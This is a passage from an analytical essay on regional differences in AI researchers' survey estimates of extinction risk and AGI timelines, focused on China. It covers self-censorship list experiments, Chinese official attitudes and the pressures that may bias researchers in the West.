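
Most of the Asian-educated researchers in the 2019 survey had left Asia, so a poll of people living in China is weak evidence about their surroundings.

The questions also differ greatly. The Melbourne survey asked how the benefits of a particular use of AI compare with the risks "for you personally". A researcher could reasonably answer that a medical chatbot does her more good than harm and still put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. The survey's list of 13 negative outcomes included hacking, job loss and system failure, but not extinction or AI escaping human control.

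The elite Chinese students surveyed in 2024 were also mostly optimistic, and few saw AI as a threat to humanity. From their answers, one would have expected the median estimate of extinction risk in the 2023 results for researchers to be lower for Asia than for North America.

### Applications and general intelligence

Another explanation is that people in China hear about different kinds of AI. The New York Times describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots that help people avoid hospital queues, and apps that help them choose shoes. Xi Jinping has told the industry to prioritise practical applications, and an official plan from August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Many leading American companies have instead concentrated on building the most advanced models or artificial general intelligence. Brookings'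 *China is running multiple AI races* calls the United States "obsessed" with the race to build such systems.

A researcher who thinks of AI as a tool for practical improvements, such as shorter hospital queues, has less reason to think about machines that outperform people at everything. By this reasoning, people in China should give later, or at least less confident, dates for HLMI. But the conference surveys found earlier dates among researchers educated in Asia.

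The order of events also counts against this explanation. The regional gap in timelines was already 44 years in mid-2016. China published its national plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, and the rush to build chatbots into everyday apps came years later. The gap existed before the debate began, so the debate cannot have caused it, although it might have narrowed or widened the gap since then.

The contrast between the countries is also less sharp among specialists. *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* (WIRED, June 2026) describes a conference in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district with sessions on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI models could keep improving their own code. According to Angus in *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence*, WIRED reported growing fear among Chinese researchers of a "Chernobyl" moment in the race for superhuman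 AI. Angus also quotes a Chinese researcher who compared the situation to driving faster and faster while the road narrows and the fog thickens.

The New York Times article is mainly about policymakers, companies and the public, while WIRED's is about top AI experts, so their seemingly contradictory headlines can both be right if Chinese experts are more worried than the Chinese public. Neither article measures how common worry is among researchers, and experts who attend a conference with sessions on self-improving AI may be more interested in its dangers than their colleagues.

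The debate in China has also changed since 2023. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and will matter enormously. According to jacquesthibs, by November 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

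People who believe that machines will match humans but never greatly surpass them should give early dates for HLMI and low estimates of extinction. This belief could help explain Asia's early dates, but not its higher extinction median. To separate the two beliefs, a new survey could ask how likely AI is to go far beyond human ability after matching it.

Some people in the industry suggest that the danger feels more distant in China because Chinese models are behind American ones. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. If this explanation is right, researchers at Chinese companies should become more worried as their models catch up. But it can't explain the higher Asian median in 2023, when Chinese models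 were also behind.

### How surveys measure self-censorship in China

Researchers in China might also give answers they do not believe. Political scientists have used list experiments to test for this on political questions.

They divide respondents into two groups at random. One group reads three harmless statements. The other reads the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for Xi Jinping. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.15, the sensitive statement must account for the extra 0.65, so about 65% of people agree with it:

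2.15 − 1.50 = 0.65

The political scientists then ask the sensitive question directly and compare the results. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese government by 16 to 22 percentage points. Its online sample was younger, wealthier, more educated and more urban than the country as a whole.

Another team ran two larger tests, in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each. It matched the samples to the 2010 census by age, gender, income and province. The direct answers below are from June, and the list results are approximate figures for the two surveys.

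| Statement | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| Believes the government works for the people | 91% | 65% |
| Believes China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |
| Does not protest because of fear | 8% | Nearly 40% |

The last two columns for protest are not exactly comparable, because the team put the direct question about fear only to people who had already said they would not protest. The other three rows do not have this problem, and they show large gaps. The team suspects that even the list experiment overstates support, since some people may worry that the authorities can see anything they type online.

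Other list experiments in China have found less self-censorship, from none to 14 percentage points. *In Search of Self-Censorship* instead compares how often people skip questions about their government with how often they skip harmless ones. In many authoritarian countries, people skipped political questions no more often than people in democracies. Self-censorship was higher where leaders face no electoral competition, as in China.

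It is also unclear whether AI researchers would be especially cautious. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and many AI researchers in China are young, well paid and live in cities. But the 2020 results imply that college graduates exaggerated their support less than people with little schooling did. Both groups reported about the same support when asked directly, but in the list experiment, support was 10 to 20 points higher among graduates.

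These experiments concern loyalty to the Communist Party, a topic on which the safe answer is obvious. They do not show which answer about AI would be safe, or whether people in China feel any need to give one.

### Which answer about AI would be safe?

Some evidence suggests that researchers would be safer giving a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The New York Times reports that officials may be silencing people who are pessimistic about AI, because the government promotes it as a source of economic growth. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement.

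The Chinese government has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". In *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on the dangers of AI in September 2026 without mentioning human extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could threaten social stability, and his second was cyberattacks.

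But mentioning extinction does not seem dangerous in China. Official Chinese documents include loss of control among the risks of AI, and Xi has warned against letting AI "spiral out of control". Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and one of China's best-known computer scientists, has said publicly that AI could pose an existential risk. So has Yi Zeng, who ran the 2021 survey on strong AI. Cowhig (2026) translates a September report from the state-run Global Times, with a headline calling it a "Doomsday Warning", about American researchers who fear that AI could destroy humanity this decade.

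The strongest official language came in November 2026, when the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations. As jacquesthibs notes, the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

Public statements are poor evidence of private opinions in either direction. logogram warns in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that the political system makes Chinese experts' public comments hard to interpret. Lawfare describes a system in which experts can give advice within politically permitted limits but cannot independently pressure the government. DigiChina's *Forum* reports that officials and academics spoke carefully on stage at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Yao and Zeng show that a prominent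 scientist can talk about existential risk, but a junior researcher may not feel as free.

The safest answer may be that AI is dangerous but the state can control it. This fits both official warnings about AI and official enthusiasm for it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to prevent harmful ones.

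In the whole 2023 sample, the median answer to the extinction question was higher for the loss-of-control wording than for the general one. If researchers in China feel pressure to express confidence in control, that difference should be smaller or reversed among people living there.

The possible effect on the Asian result depends heavily on which answer feels safe. Suppose a third of the Asian-educated respondents lived in China in 2023, and 50% of the whole Asian-educated group gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the minimum consistent with their median. Now suppose that fear changed the share in China by 25 percentage points, about as much as in the 2020 political surveys. That would change the share for the whole Asian-educated group by about eight points:

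25 ÷ 3 ≈ 8

| Answer that feels safe in China | Reported Asian share giving at least 10% | True Asian share | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 58% | 44.5% |
| High | 50% | 42% | 44.5% |

The real gap would be more than twice the reported one if researchers felt safer giving low answers, and it would reverse if they felt safer giving high ones. The second case is hard to believe, because researchers would have to exaggerate the danger of a technology that their government was promoting. A 25-point effect is probably too large, since a question about AI is less sensitive than one about Xi. Most of the official warnings and dismissals described above date from 2026, so they could not have influenced answers in October 2023.

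A list experiment on AI would be a more direct test. The sensitive statement could be "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". With 1,000 respondents, however, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if about half of the respondents agreed with each harmless statement, compared with about three points for a direct question. The experiment could detect self-censorship as strong as that in the 2020 surveys, but it could not confirm a regional gap of 5.5 points.

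A simpler check would use the 2023 data. If people in Asia were afraid of the extinction question, they should have skipped it more often than people elsewhere did, relative to how often each group skipped questions about harmless topics. About 95% of all respondents answered it, so skipping was rare overall, but a frightened person could also have answered with a safe number.

### Pressures on researchers in the West

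Western researchers also have reasons to shade their answers. *Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, finds that people hold back to protect their reputations as well as out of fear of the government, including on topics that are divisive but not politically sensitive. AI catastrophe is such a topic in many places. An academic in Germany or the United States who expects colleagues to laugh at the idea may give an estimate of 1% despite believing the risk is higher.

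Working for an AI company could raise or lower a researcher's estimate. A person who builds AI for a living might not want to believe, or tell anyone, that it could kill everyone. But some companies talk about the danger openly. Thorbecke reports that Anthropic mentioned existential concerns to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, so an employee who gave a high estimate would not embarrass the company. Sceptics suspect that warnings also make a product sound more powerful. The journalist Lin (2026) reports in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that Chinese developers dismiss American alarm as hypocrisy.

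If pressure from employers mostly pushed estimates in one direction, estimates from people in companies should differ from academics' in that direction. In 2023, both groups' median estimate for extinction was 5%. That is some evidence against a large effect, though pressures in different companies could cancel out, and medians can match even when the groups differ moderately.

Funding could matter in a similar way. A researcher with a grant to prevent AI catastrophes has a reason to say they are likely, while one with a grant for medical imaging may see the subject as a distraction. The published results of the conference surveys don't break down estimates by source of funding, so they can't show whether this happens or whether it is more common in one region.

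The race between the United States and China gives people in both countries a reason to play down the risk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used Chinese competition to argue for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won several government contracts. Someone who argues that America must move faster would find it awkward to add that AI might cause human extinction. Beijing sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back.

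Thompson describes a common argument that America should slow down because AI may escape human control, but cannot because China won't. Someone who accepts this argument could support the race and still find it terrifying, so support for the race does not imply a low estimate of catastrophe.

If the AI race between the United States and China lowered researchers' estimates, the effect should be strongest in those two countries and weaker in Europe, which has less stake in who wins. Researchers educated in Europe should then have given higher estimates than those educated in North America. But the two groups had the same median in 2023, and the median for Asia, which includes China, was higher.
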